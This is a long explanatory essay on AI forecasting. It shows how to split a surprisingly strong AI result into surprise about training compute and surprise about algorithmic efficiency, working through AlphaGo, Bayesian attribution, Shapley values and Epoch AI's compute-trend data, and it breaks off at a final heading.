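# Separating surprise about compute investment from surprise about capability per unit of compute

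## Two reasons an AI result can be stronger than expected

A new AI system can do better than people expected because its developer used more computing power than they expected, or because its methods got more out of each unit of computing power. Forecasts of AI progress usually include guesses about how fast developers will scale up computing power and how fast their methods will improve. When a result exceeds the forecast, it matters which guess was wrong, and the headline score alone isn't enough to tell.

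AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is an early case in which someone tried to separate the two reasons. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that people had expected such a win to be at least a decade away. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) rated AlphaGo, as AI research, above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion.

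### AlphaGo and the hardware behind it

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, thought the leap looked larger than it was. His blog post *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) drew attention to AlphaGo's hardware. The largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 280 GPUs (graphics chips, which run neural networks quickly), far more than any earlier Go program was reported to use. Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs.

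DeepMind had measured how much the hardware mattered by running the same program on different machines. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908.

| Program | Hardware while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 |
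| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

The cluster mattered much more for beating a professional than for beating other programs. On these numbers, the eight-GPU machine would have been roughly an even match for Fan Hui, while the 176-GPU version should have won about four games in five against him. But the eight-GPU machine was already rated 961 points above Crazy Stone and won 494 of 495 games against rival programs. Moving to 280 GPUs added only 278 points.

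Brundage's best evidence is the one-GPU version, which he described as only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen, another leading program. But a lot hangs on that one row. The second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112 between them, and the four after that added 40. AlphaGo uses two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions, and a single GPU has to serve both, so the one-GPU version was probably starved in a way that says little about the algorithm on modest hardware. Starting from one GPU, hardware accounts for about 80% of the 1,239 points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo. Starting from two GPUs, it accounts for about 35%. (Both figures are rough. Crazy Stone played at five seconds a move, while the games that varied AlphaGo's hardware allowed two.)

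Nobody knows how strong Crazy Stone would have been on a comparable cluster, a test that Brundage said he would like to see. Silver and colleagues ran the opposite test by removing both neural networks from AlphaGo and leaving it on the eight-GPU machine. Its rating fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. The networks therefore added more than 1,400 points. But they were the only part of the program that used the GPUs, so one could also credit those points to the chips. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, had already listed this among the ways hardware and software interact, since better software can let a program use more hardware.

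All of this concerns the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, or inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a trained model. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed far less hardware to play but used a great deal of compute in training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero on one machine with four TPUs (Google's own AI chips), against 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that had played Fan Hui on 176 GPUs. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points when the researchers trained every variant on the same data. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the algorithm for the gain in strength and efficiency, which seems right for the hardware used in play. But AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, and OpenAI's *AI and Compute*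 placed it at the far end of a 300,000-fold rise since 2012 in the compute used to train well-known AI systems. Counting only the four chips it played on would therefore miss most of the compute behind its result.

### Forecasts for a stated level of effort, data and hardware

Brundage wanted to adjust for more than hardware. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two, and it learned from a large collection of human games. A large, well-funded group of experts should be expected to make progress on a problem it chooses. The estimates that superhuman play was a decade away were also less well supported than the press coverage suggested. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by about a year. Progress slowed after 2011, so AlphaGo may still have been a few years early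 by the ordinary trend. But small teams with small machines had produced that trend, and a forecaster could have anticipated that a large project would exceed it.

Brundage proposed that people regularly forecast a range of outcomes for different levels of effort, data and hardware. They could then compare a result with the forecast for the resources it used. Without such forecasts, he argued, breakthroughs "may seem more surprising than they really should be." He had earlier suggested in *Modeling Progress in AI* that researchers speak of several "states of the art" and state the hardware, data and human help behind each one. It is useful to know both how a program performs on an ordinary desktop and how it performs on the world's largest cluster.

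For today's large models, outsiders can quantify training compute more easily than effort or data. The rest of the method therefore conditions on training compute, and any contribution from a bigger team or a better dataset appears as efficiency.

### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, treats it as a proxy for what a model can do. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The similar term FLOPS refers to speed, in operations per second. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS (10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP (*AI Sovereignty*,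 2026). OpenAI estimated that AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train. By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Counting operations, rather than dollars or chips, separates the two causes of a surprise. If a cheaper chip lets a developer carry out twice as many operations for the same money, the extra operations count as more compute, whether or not the training method improved. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns that without such a fixed unit, people can absorb each engineering gain into a new definition of compute, making efficiency gains hard to distinguish from changes in how compute is counted.

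During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. More compute allows for more parameters, more examples, or both. The error then tends to fall along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. In the usual form, a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the error that training can still remove. Returns diminish because each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and has less error left to reduce. They are also fairly regular, so a forecaster can predict roughly how far a given amount of compute should lower the error.

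That holds for a fixed method, but methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. It includes gains from better data, since a model that learns from cleaner or more useful examples needs fewer operations to reach the same level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of roughly threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. The same progress can also be measured as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both ways.

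Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it to compare two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as many operations to train. Algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year for four years, which made each operation about 80 times as effective (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). GPT-4 therefore had about 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. With GPT-2's methods, OpenAI would have needed about 800,000 times GPT-2's training compute to get the same result.

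The multiplication assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer who trains at an unprecedented scale may therefore see an apparent efficiency gain that is due to the scale. AlphaGo's networks posed much the same problem because they needed GPUs to be useful.

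Separating the two reasons also requires a measure of capability. Go programs can play each other, so an Elo rating puts them on one scale. Researchers test general-purpose models on dozens of different benchmarks (standard tests), and two models released a few years apart may have few or none in common. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models tested on different ones can be compared.

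### The two surprises

Suppose that before a release, a forecaster writes down how much compute they expect the developer to use. The compute surprise is the difference between the compute the developer actually used and that estimate.

The forecaster also needs a compute-conditional expectation, which is the capability one should expect from a model given its release date and training compute. The date matters because methods improve every year, so a model that beats last year's by the usual margin with the same training compute is not a surprise. The efficiency surprise is the gap between the model's capability and the capability expected for its release date and training compute.

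People were attributing progress that hardware couldn't explain to better methods before large language models existed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes how Katja Grace did this for chess and Go in 2013. She estimated how many rating points each doubling of hardware had added, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. An efficiency surprise is what remains after also subtracting the improvement in methods that people already expected. Because it is a remainder, it includes any errors in the estimates used to calculate it. If an outsider underestimates a model's training compute, the effect of the uncounted compute is mistaken for better methods.

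Each surprise can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. In the hypothetical releases below, "efficiency" means efficiency relative to what people expected for that date.

| Compute | Efficiency | Hypothetical release |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | A lab uses twice the expected compute at 1.5 times the expected efficiency; effective compute is triple the forecast and everyone is startled. |
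| Higher | Lower | A lab uses three times the expected compute at two-thirds of the expected efficiency; the model looks like a breakthrough, though its methods fell short. |
| Lower | Higher | A lab uses half the expected compute at twice the expected efficiency; the score lands on the forecast and nobody notices a surprise. |
| Lower | Lower | A lab uses half the expected compute at half the expected efficiency; the model is a plain disappointment. |

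Comparing scores with forecasts will always miss the case in the third row. The forecaster made two errors, each by a factor of two, but they cancel out, so the prediction looks correct. If the lab then spends the full expected amount on its next model with the same methods, the forecast for that model will be too low.

More compute can also hide weaker-than-expected methods, as seems to have happened with one of Brundage's own forecasts. At the start of 2017, he gave 80% odds that the best AI system's median score across a set of Atari video games would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester. Ape-X reached 434%, so the forecast came true. But Ape-X used far more computing power and far more practice per game than the systems whose trend he had extrapolated. The best result he knew of on comparable resources was Rainbow's 223%.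 Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped judge the forecasts, thought they failed when systems were compared at equal compute. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored the prediction as true because he hadn't specified a compute level, but added that without the caveat about compute, readers might think there had been more progress than there was.

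## How to divide one surprise into two parts

Brundage could have built the caveat about compute into his Atari forecast by making two forecasts: how much compute the best system would use, and how high a system would score at each level of compute. Together these make a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every combination of compute and capability. With C for compute and Y for capability,

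p(C, Y) = p(C) × p(Y | C)

The bar means "given", so p(Y | C) is the probability that a model trained with compute C has capability Y. It includes both the compute-conditional expectation and the uncertainty around it. The same step works for longer chains of events. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) uses it to work from the season, through rain and sprinklers, to the chance that a pavement is slippery, making one conditional forecast at a time.

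### Surprise as improbability

Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is by the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: an outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of a quarter carries two. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the joint forecast gives

−log p(C, Y) = −log p(C) − log p(Y | C)

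By the chain rule, the total surprise is the surprise at the compute plus the surprise at the capability once the compute is known.

Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to the compute bracket that came up and, given that compute, 40% to the capability bracket that came up. The pair had a 4% chance, which is 4.6 bits of surprise, 3.3 from compute and 1.3 from capability. If the two probabilities had been 40% and 10%, the release would have been just as surprising overall, but mostly because of its capability. The chain rule also makes it possible to measure the surprise when a release reaches a likely score with half the expected compute and twice the expected efficiency, because that combination of compute and score was unlikely.

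Measuring surprise in bits is awkward for forecasting. The number of bits depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes, so someone who assigns equal probability to 20 brackets will record 4.3 bits whatever happens. A bigger problem is that bits don't show the direction of the surprise. Half the expected compute and twice the expected compute may be equally improbable, and so equally surprising in bits, but the first should usually lower the forecast for the next model and the second should raise it.

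### The signed version

To keep the sign, a forecaster can work with effective compute. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Subtracting what the forecaster expected from each term leaves

surprise in log effective compute = surprise in log compute + surprise in log efficiency

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its core input because one number is simpler to track than raw FLOP and improvements in methods separately. But a forecaster who tracks only effective compute can't tell whether they misjudged raw FLOP, the improvements in methods, or both.

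Suppose a forecaster expects a lab to train its next model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and expects each operation to do the work of about three operations in the reference year. In powers of ten, expected compute is 26.0 and expected efficiency is 0.5, so expected effective compute is 26.5. The forecaster's standard deviation is 0.3 for compute and 0.2 for efficiency, so they see about a two-in-three chance that compute will fall within a factor of 2 of their guess, and the same chance that efficiency will fall within a factor of 1.6.

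The lab then releases the model without disclosing its compute, and the test scores imply effective compute of 27.1. That is 0.6 above the forecast, or four times as much effective compute.

If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. Compute contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and efficiency 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.13. The standard deviation for effective compute is the square root of that, 0.36. The result is about 1.7 standard deviations too high, and this forecaster should see a result at least that high roughly one time in twenty.

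The best estimate of each cause's part in the surprise is its share of the total variance:

- Compute: 0.09 / 0.13 = 69%, and 69% of 0.6 is 0.415, a factor of 2.6.
- Efficiency: 0.04 / 0.13 = 31%, and 31% of 0.6 is 0.185, a factor of 1.5.

The two factors multiply to the original factor of four. Compute gets the larger factor because the forecaster was less certain about it and so more likely to be far off.

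Robert Lucas's 1973 paper *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* applies the same rule to prices. In its model, a seller sees the price of their own goods rise and can't tell whether all prices are rising or only theirs. The seller's best guess divides the unexpected rise between the two causes in proportion to how much each usually varies. Where the general price level is very volatile, sellers attribute nearly all of the rise to inflation and hardly change how much they produce. Lucas's estimates for 1953–67 fit this. When total spending grew one percentage point faster in the United States, real output rose by about 0.9% in the same year. In Argentina, where spending was far more volatile, it rose by about 0.01%.

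Two AI forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same surprise, just as American and Argentine sellers could from the same price rise. The 69% in the example depends entirely on how uncertain the forecaster was about compute and efficiency beforehand. A second forecaster with the same central guesses, but a standard deviation of 0.2 for compute and 0.3 for efficiency, would attribute 69% of the same surprise to efficiency. The model's scores can't settle the disagreement because both forecasters have already used them.

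Test scores are also an imperfect guide to effective compute. If estimating effective compute from them introduces an error with a standard deviation of 0.15, a third variance of 0.0225 is added to the sum. Compute's share of the surprise falls to 59% and efficiency's to 26%, and the forecaster should attribute the remaining 15% to measurement error. The rest of the example omits this error to keep the arithmetic short.

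### Adding an outside estimate of compute

Suppose an analyst estimates the model's training compute from evidence such as its hardware and training time, and gets 26.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The forecaster's own estimate after the release was 26.0 + 0.415 = 26.415, and its variance had already fallen to 0.09 × 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.0277, a standard deviation of 0.17.

To combine two independent estimates, one weights each by the inverse of its variance. The forecaster's figure gets a weight of 1 / 0.0277 = 36.1 and the analyst's gets 1 / 0.0225 = 44.4, or 45% and 55% of the total weight. The weighted average is 26.52. The compute surprise is now 0.52, a factor of 3.3, which leaves 0.08 for efficiency, a factor of 1.2.

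| Stage | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Split of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 26.0 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.36 | none yet |
| Scores known, compute undisclosed | 26.42 ± 0.17 | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 27.1 | 2.6× and 1.5× |
| With the analyst's estimate | 26.52 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 27.1 | 3.3× and 1.2× |

In the last row, the efficiency surprise is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which gives about a 23% chance that the lab's methods were less efficient than expected. So the forecaster can be fairly confident that the lab used more compute than expected, but can't say much about its methods.

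This method requires the analyst to have estimated compute without using the scores. If the analyst reasoned that such a capable model must have taken a lot of compute, the forecaster would be counting the scores twice. Likewise, if the estimate rests on a press report the forecaster had already used to arrive at 26.0, the forecaster would be counting that report twice.

### Explaining away

The analyst's estimate contained no information about the lab's methods, yet it lowered the forecaster's opinion of them. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, called this explaining away. In Pearl and Russell's example, a wet pavement makes it more likely both that it rained and that a sprinkler is on. Someone who then sees the sprinkler running should think rain less likely, even though the sprinkler has no effect on rain, because it already accounts for the wet pavement.

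The effect is strongest when two causes add up to a known total. *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a program that draws two random whole numbers from 0 to 9 and keeps only the pairs that sum to 9. The draws are independent, but in the pairs that remain, each number determines the other. Similarly, once the forecaster accepts 27.1 as the total, each 0.1 they add to compute must be subtracted from efficiency.

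Later evidence can also reverse the effect. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes how people reasoned aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. Small paw prints on the furniture made most people think a cold less likely. When a small dog then barked in the next room, a cold seemed more likely again, because the dog could have left the prints. An AI forecaster might reason the same way after a strong release. News that the lab had opened a large new data center would shift credit from methods to compute. If the forecaster then learned that the lab uses the building to serve customers, much of that credit should shift back to methods.

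Explaining away doesn't always happen. For causes that are either present or absent, Henrion and Druzdzel showed that it depends on two products. The first is the chance of the effect when both causes are present times its chance when neither is. The second is its chance when only one cause is present times its chance when only the other is. If the first product is smaller than the second, evidence for one cause lowers belief in the other, and if it is larger, that evidence raises it.

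Suppose a huge training run and a new method each had an independent 20% chance beforehand. In one case, either alone gives a 60% chance of a startling score, both together give 90%, and neither gives 5%. The product of the chances for both and neither (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045) is smaller than the product for each alone (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so explaining away applies. A startling score raises belief in the new method from 20% to 51%, and learning that the run was huge lowers it to 27%.

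In a second case, the method works well only at scale. The method and a huge run together still give a 90% chance of the score, but either alone gives 10% and neither gives 2%. The products are now 0.018 (both times neither) and 0.01 (one alone times the other alone), so the pattern reverses. The score raises belief in the method to 64%, and news of the huge run raises it further, to 69%. In Henrion and Druzdzel's own example, smoke makes someone who has found flammable material more inclined to suspect a spark. AlphaGo was probably closer to this second case, since its neural networks needed GPUs to be useful.

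*Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) showed that the test can fail when the effect has other causes that nobody has observed, and proposed a stricter test. AI releases often have such causes. For instance, a lab may have let the model use more inference compute during evaluation.

### When compute and efficiency are correlated

The 69% is also based on the assumption that the forecaster's errors on compute and efficiency were unrelated, but they will often be related. A lab usually tries a method on small models first and pays for a large run if the trials go well, so a surprisingly large run is a sign of a good method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the influence may also run the other way, because researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale in response to growing compute. The errors could also be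 negatively correlated if labs that are short of chips work harder on efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found weak evidence that developers of smaller models get more out of their compute.

When the errors are correlated, each cause's share is its own variance plus the covariance, divided by the variance of the total. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Compute's share becomes (0.09 + 0.03) / (0.13 + 0.06) = 63%.

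| Correlation | Compute's share | Compute | Efficiency | Chance of a result this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 86% | 3.3× | 1.2× | 1% |
| 0 | 69% | 2.6× | 1.5× | 5% |
| +0.5 | 63% | 2.4× | 1.7× | 8% |

A positive correlation changes the split only a little here, but it matters much more if the lab discloses its compute. If the lab announces exactly 26.6 and there is no correlation, the forecaster should expect effective compute of 26.6 + 0.5 = 27.1. The scores imply the same figure, so there is no efficiency surprise. With a correlation of 0.5, the larger run should also raise expected efficiency by 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.2, so the forecaster should expect 27.3. The model falls 0.2 short of this, which means its efficiency is 63% of what one should expect from a lab that chose to run its method at that scale.

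The second reading seems right if small trials prompted the large run. A lab that commits four times the expected compute to a method has probably found something better than average. But a forecaster can't estimate the correlation from the scores of a single release, and would need a record of many past releases with known compute.

### The order of counting

In the correlated case, a forecaster who hears about compute first raises the forecast by 0.8 (0.6 for the compute itself and 0.2 for what it suggests about the method), then lowers it by 0.2 when the scores arrive. Suppose instead that the lab publishes its method first, and outsiders measure its efficiency at exactly the expected 0.5. The forecast doesn't change until news of the compute raises it by 0.6. The model and the total change are the same in both orders, but the efficiency surprise is −0.2 when compute comes first and zero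 when efficiency comes first.

The split between compute and efficiency can depend on which is counted first, even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a lab is expected to have 100 units of effective compute, but it uses twice the expected compute at 1.5 times the expected efficiency. If we count compute first, the total goes from 100 to 200 and then to 300, so each contributes 100. If we count efficiency first, the total goes from 100 to 150 and then to 300, so efficiency contributes 50 and compute 150. Doing the split in base-10 logarithms removes this problem, because a doubling adds 0.30 whether it is counted first or second.

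Logarithms don't separate the two causes when they interact. The usual practice credits efficiency with whatever compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. Since better methods have helped mostly at large scale, the paper offers an extreme alternative to multiplying compute and efficiency. In this alternative, better algorithms raise capability proportionally until there is too little training compute to make use of them, after which capability stays at the square of training compute.

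As a numerical example of that alternative, suppose algorithms and compute both start at 10, which gives a capability of 100. Raising both to 100 increases capability to 10,000. If the algorithms improve first, capability stays at 100 until compute increases, so compute gets credit for the whole hundredfold gain. If compute increases first, capability rises tenfold, and the better algorithms then raise it another tenfold. Depending on the order, better algorithms get credit for none of the progress or, on a logarithmic scale, half of it.

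The standard remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which is a cause's contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the causes. Here algorithms get the average of zero and one power of ten, or 0.5, and compute gets the average of two and one, or 1.5. So a quarter of the gain goes to algorithms and three quarters to compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this method to image-recognition models with three causes (algorithms, compute and data), which means averaging over six orders. It attributed 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L.

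Shapley values always add up to the total, and they give equal credit to two causes that play identical roles. But the answer still depends on several choices, including the scale of measurement and the starting point. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their calculation in log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100% accuracy, and no algorithmic share moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. The scale therefore made little difference for their data, but the example of 100 and 300 units gives no reason to expect this in general. As for the starting point, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the older method and the compute level used for comparison.

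Each cause's share also depends on how the causes are listed. Suppose a gain appears only when a lab has more compute, a new architecture and a new dataset all at once. If we count these as three causes, each gets a third of the credit. If we group architecture and dataset under "efficiency", compute gets half, even though nothing about the model has changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) divides progress among four causes (more parameters, more data, and more efficient use of each), while Mertens and colleagues apply Shapley values to compute, shared progress and differences between companies. Readers shouldn't compare the percentages from such studies as if they measured the same thing.

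Averaging over orders makes most sense for history, when nobody has a reason to prefer one order. A forecaster usually has a reason to count compute first, because signs of a large training run tend to appear before the model does and the compute-conditional expectation takes compute as given. This order attributes any gain that needed both causes to efficiency, because efficiency is counted second.

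### News that arrives before the release

A forecaster who hears in March about a large training run shouldn't wait for the release in September to raise the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each is. If they expect the news to make them more optimistic on average, they should be more optimistic already.

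Suppose the forecaster hears a rumor of a new cluster (a large group of linked chips) and gives it a one in four chance of being ready for the lab's next run. They expect compute of 26.6 if it is ready and 25.8 if it isn't, so their forecast today has to be 0.25 × 26.6 + 0.75 × 25.8 = 26.0. Learning that the cluster is ready should raise the forecast by 0.6, and learning that it isn't should lower it by 0.2. If an announcement would have raised the forecast, each month without one should lower it slightly.

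The forecaster in this example is 75% sure that the next news will lower the forecast. That is reasonable as long as a smaller chance of a larger move the other way balances it, a point that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. The essay's main example is someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then unreleased, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Carlsmith worries that people in this position will say 10%, because the model still feels abstract, and then jump to 50% once they see it.

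He also shows that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will later grow x-fold. Forecasts about AI capabilities can break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance that a model will pass some difficult test by the end of next year. They also give a 50% chance that a lab will announce a run ten times larger than any before, and say that this would raise their estimate to 10%. Then their probability should already be at least 5%.

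If the analyst's estimate in the worked example arrives before the release, the forecaster combines the earlier 26.0 ± 0.3 with the analyst's 26.6 ± 0.15 and gets 26.48 ± 0.13 for compute. Expected effective compute rises from 26.5 to 26.98. When the scores then imply 27.1, only 0.12 of surprise is left, a factor of 1.3 instead of four. Since the forecaster is now surer about compute than about efficiency, 69% of this remaining surprise goes to efficiency. The two steps together give the same totals as before, 3.3× for compute and 1.2× for efficiency, so the order of the news affects only when the forecaster is surprised.

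Forecasters can check their own records for overreaction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that if a forecaster updates correctly, the expected squared movement of the forecast equals the expected fall in its variance. In the example, the analyst's estimate cuts the variance of effective compute from 0.13 to 0.058, so the forecaster should expect a squared movement of 0.072, or a typical move of about 0.27, but the actual move was 0.48. One large move is weak evidence of overreaction, but a forecaster whose squared moves are larger on average than the expected fall in variance over many releases is overreacting.

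Someone who ignored all news about training runs and updated their forecasts only on release day could still pass that check, because the forecasts would be consistent with the little information they used. A better test for them is whether their release-day surprises tend to be larger after reports of a big training run. If so, they should have updated when those reports came out.

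## Estimating training compute before and after a release

In the worked example, the forecaster expected a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and an analyst later estimated that it used about four times as much. Forecasters usually make such a forecast by starting from the growth of the largest training runs and adjusting for what they know about chips, data centers and budgets.

### Extending the trend

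The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (roughly, the largest of their day) has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated in November 2026.

The rate depends on which models one includes. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted the trend in several ways, using data up to May of that year:

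| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at any time | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The third row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of the Go program, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the estimated growth after 2018 to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI advised assuming 4–5× a year. Projections from the two ends of that range differ by 25% after one year and by about a factor of three after five.

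Epoch AI checked both growth rates by extending them from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The projections were 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra appeared. Epoch AI's estimates of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Gemini Ultra each fall between the two projections for that date.

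This support is weaker than it looks because the fitted rates already reflected data from 2023. A forecaster in June 2020 would have found past growth rates from 3× to 7× a year, and the training compute projected from those two rates differs by a factor of about ten by the time of GPT-4.

The range has held up since then, at least until mid-2025. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 gives 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025, and 5× a year gives 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of, although the trend would by then have reached roughly 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Either labs have slowed down or outsiders can no longer tell how much compute the newest models took. The second seems quite likely, given how little most labs now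 publish, so this evidence alone isn't a good reason to lower the estimated growth rate.

### Chips, data centers and budgets

A trend can't show that one lab is short of chips or that another is about to open a huge cluster. But a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see much of the hardware before anyone trains a model on it. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known AI data center, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

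To estimate a training run's compute from the size of the cluster, a forecaster has to assume how long the run lasts and how fast the chips work. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 100 days as a typical length for the largest runs and 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second as the peak speed of an H100. Chips in large runs average perhaps 40% of their peak speed. At these values, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in one run, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. This figure works best as a ceiling, because the owner may rent out part of the cluster or use it to serve customers.

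Worldwide chip deliveries are a poorer guide to the next model's training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5× a year, half as fast as training compute. Labs have made up the difference partly by training for longer and partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4× a year. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Epoch AI notes that once labs use most of the chip supply, their growth will depend more directly on total production.

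Budgets give similar information. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Chip performance per dollar has been rising 1.49× a year, so the money should buy about 4.5 times as much computing as in 2025, assuming rental prices fall at the same rate as chip prices. Across the industry, training costs have grown about 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 5.2× a year, very close to the growth in training compute.

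Spending guidance from a large, diversified company is harder to use. Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $125–145 billion in 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). But Meta also needs computers for its other products, and outsiders don't know how it divides them, so Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's frontier lab at the end of 2025 ranges from 606,000 to 1,638,000 H100-equivalents.

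### Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

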